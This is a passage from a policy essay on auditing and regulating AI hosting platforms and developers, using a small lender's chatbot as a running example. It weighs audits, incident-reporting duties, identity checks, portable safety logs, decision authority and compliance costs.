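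The audit is also narrow. According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, it checks whether a developer complies with its own published safety framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. A vague framework would be easy to comply with. The framework concerns catastrophes, which the senate's text defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A $500,000 loss in refunds and legal fees from the lender's chatbot would fall far below the financial threshold.

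The White House Accord has an earlier deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance. Langenbucher recommends a similar arrangement because assessors need a way to raise concerns without going through the executives whose work they judge.

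The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Desai adds that the Accord doesn't say who may conduct an audit or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and so would benefit from stricter requirements. But the criticism fits what happened in other industries where clients could choose a lenient auditor.

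Both schemes examine developers. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest model-hosting clouds, didn't sign the Accord. If the lender uses one of Anthropic's models through Amazon's Bedrock, the Accord covers Anthropic but not Amazon, whose platform screens the answers. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the promised controls should stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Anthropic could pass an audit of those controls even if the lender's chatbot quoted last year's late fee from an old document. Neither scheme can show that a particular deployment is safe, because neither inspects it.

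### What auditors and platforms can each do

An auditor who did examine the lender would have different strengths from a platform.

| Condition | Platform | Independent auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can check every message and block it at once | Can judge policies and individual cases, usually afterwards |
| Information | Sees many customers' traffic but few of the lender's records | Can read the lender's records but usually only a sample |
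| Independence | Earns money from the lender's use of models | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor |
| Accountability | Mostly to customers, under its own contract | To an accrediting body, where one exists |
| Replaceability | The lender has to change its software | The lender can hire another firm, perhaps a more lenient one |

An auditor who reads only a small sample of conversations will probably miss rare mistakes. Suppose the chatbot has 500,000 conversations a year and wrongly tells the borrower to skip a payment in 50 of them, or one in 10,000. An auditor who read 500 conversations at random would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any of those 50. If the mistake occurred in one conversation in 100, the chance of seeing it would be over 99%.

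An auditor can improve these odds by concentrating on conversations about missed payments. The platform's software can search all 500,000, but only after someone defines the mistake. The lender would get the most from both if the auditor compared some answers with loan agreements, found the mistake, and had the software look for every similar answer. The platform would still have to stop harmful messages itself, since the audit may come months later.

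### Duties to report failures and identify customers

The Senate's text of SB 315 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that only hosts someone else's model has no such duty. Lawmakers could require platforms to tell their customers and a regulator when a control fails. These reports would inform customers as well as hold platforms accountable, because a customer like the lender can't see that a filter has started to miss more scams across the whole platform.

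A reporting duty works best when it names countable events, like the large cash deposits that Commonwealth Bank had to report. A platform might have to report any guardrail that stopped running for more than an hour, or any release whose recall on a standard test fell by more than five percentage points.

A duty to report falls in recall could punish the platforms that test their filters most thoroughly, because a platform that never tests would have no fall to report. The law would therefore need to require regular tests and treat prompt reports leniently. Similarly, US aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who quickly report an unintentional violation.

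Another proposal would make platforms verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Ansari discusses a version by Egan and Heim for companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI. Verification is easier for those companies because customers who train large models are few, identifiable and committed to long jobs. But a platform that sells access to finished models receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. Ansari also warns that monitoring each request affects users' privacy more than monitoring a training run does.

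A platform could reduce both problems by checking identity once, when a customer opens an account. The lender would identify itself, and its borrowers could keep their names from the platform. If the law exempted accounts that spent less than $1,000 a month, however, a fraud ring could split $100,000 of monthly model use among 101 accounts. Anthropic has found networks of more than 5,000 fraudulent accounts, so the platform would still have to look for links between small customers.

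Those networks show that false accounts are a real problem, but they are weaker evidence that identity checks would solve it, because criminals can use stolen identities or buy access from a reseller. A duty to check identities would help platforms keep out banned customers and warn victims, but it would not correct an honest lender's advice.

### Logs that the lender can take with it

The deployer also needs to be able to leave the platform, and a right to export logs would mainly help with that. The lender could keep evidence and compare a new platform with the old one on the same conversations. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, already lets customers of cloud services switch providers and take the data generated by their use, though not the provider's trade secrets.

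The format of safety records matters as much as the right to a copy of them. Bedrock and Foundry use the same labels for different settings, so the next platform would misread a log that recorded only "High". A useful export would include each message, the filter's score and what it measured, the threshold, the release, and the action taken.

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, recommends a record of this kind for actions by AI agents. It would cover five stages: checking whether the action is allowed, opening it, recording the assumptions behind it, approving it, and recording the outcome. The record would be tied to the action rather than to one platform's session, so the lender could still read it after changing suppliers. Wang is affiliated with Ond Holdings Inc. and promotes the design, called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions. The paper doesn't test whether companies that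 use the design make fewer mistakes.

Portable logs create another copy of borrowers' private conversations that thieves could steal. The lender can reduce this risk by encrypting the export and deleting what it no longer needs. A common format also makes it easier for the lender to move to a more lenient platform, so a regulator might ask the lender to keep the old platform's warnings along with the messages.

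### Who should have the final say

In the same paper, Wang argues that the deployer, meaning the company that uses the model, should have final authority over consequential actions because it knows the circumstances and bears the consequences. The developer should decide whether to release a dangerous capability because it is likely to see the danger first. If an action raises both kinds of risk, both companies should have to agree. For the lender, this would mean that Anthropic could refuse to help anyone write malicious software, but only the lender could approve a borrower's repayment plan.

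Wang compares official frameworks from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada and finds that none gives developers sole authority over what other companies do with AI. Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of senior technology executives were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. Both findings concern who has responsibility, and neither shows that deployers make better decisions.

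The opposing view is that small deployers can't exercise this authority. Approving 300 repayment plans a day at a minute each would take one employee five hours, and the approvals could easily become a formality. A platform with specialists and uniform rules might catch more mistakes than a tired employee. Many small firms would also choose to leave such decisions to the platform because it is cheaper.

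Wang replies that a platform can set minimum safeguards but doesn't know the local facts, and that a company that outsources tools must still explain itself to regulators and customers. This is a good argument against giving the platform sole control, but it doesn't solve the small lender's staff shortage. Wang does concede that a platform's own controls may be enough for a while if a company uses one supplier and allows only low-risk, internal actions, but changing what a borrower owes next month is neither low-risk nor internal.

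A small lender can make most of its decisions in advance. It could let the agent set up plans of up to three months for borrowers with hardship status, and send only the exceptions to an employee. If that left 15 plans a day, the employee could spend 20 minutes on each in the same five hours. The platform could still refuse a suspicious action, as long as it couldn't approve one on the lender's behalf. If nobody at the lender can write and test such a rule, the safer choice is a chatbot that can read out balances but can't change a loan.

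### Who pays for the rules

Desai warns that small developers may be unable to afford assessments. Small platforms may have the same problem, because a test costs roughly the same however many customers a platform has. Suppose independent tests and audits cost $500,000 a year. This would be 10% of revenue for a platform with sales of $5 million, but only 0.01% for one with sales of $5 billion. If both passed the cost on to customers in proportion to their spending, a lender that spent $20,000 a year would pay an extra $2,000 at the small platform and $2 at the large one.

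Many customers would then move to the large platform. Larger US broker-dealers similarly gained market share after a rule led firms to spend more on technology. The platform rule might improve the average filter but leave more lenders exposed to the same filter's mistakes. It would also make it harder for a regulator to move any lender to another platform.

Lawmakers could fund tests of every platform through a levy in proportion to revenue, rather than exempt small platforms as SB 315 exempts developers with less revenue. A wrong late fee costs a borrower the same whichever platform the lender uses, and criminals might prefer platforms that nobody tests. If one platform with sales of $5 billion and nine with sales of $5 million each shared the $5 million cost of testing all ten, each would pay about 0.1% of its revenue, and the lender would pay about $20 more at any of them. The largest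 platform would certainly object, since it would pay nearly all the cost of testing its rivals. But regulators and customers would have comparable results for all ten platforms, and the lender would have more than one tested platform to choose from.
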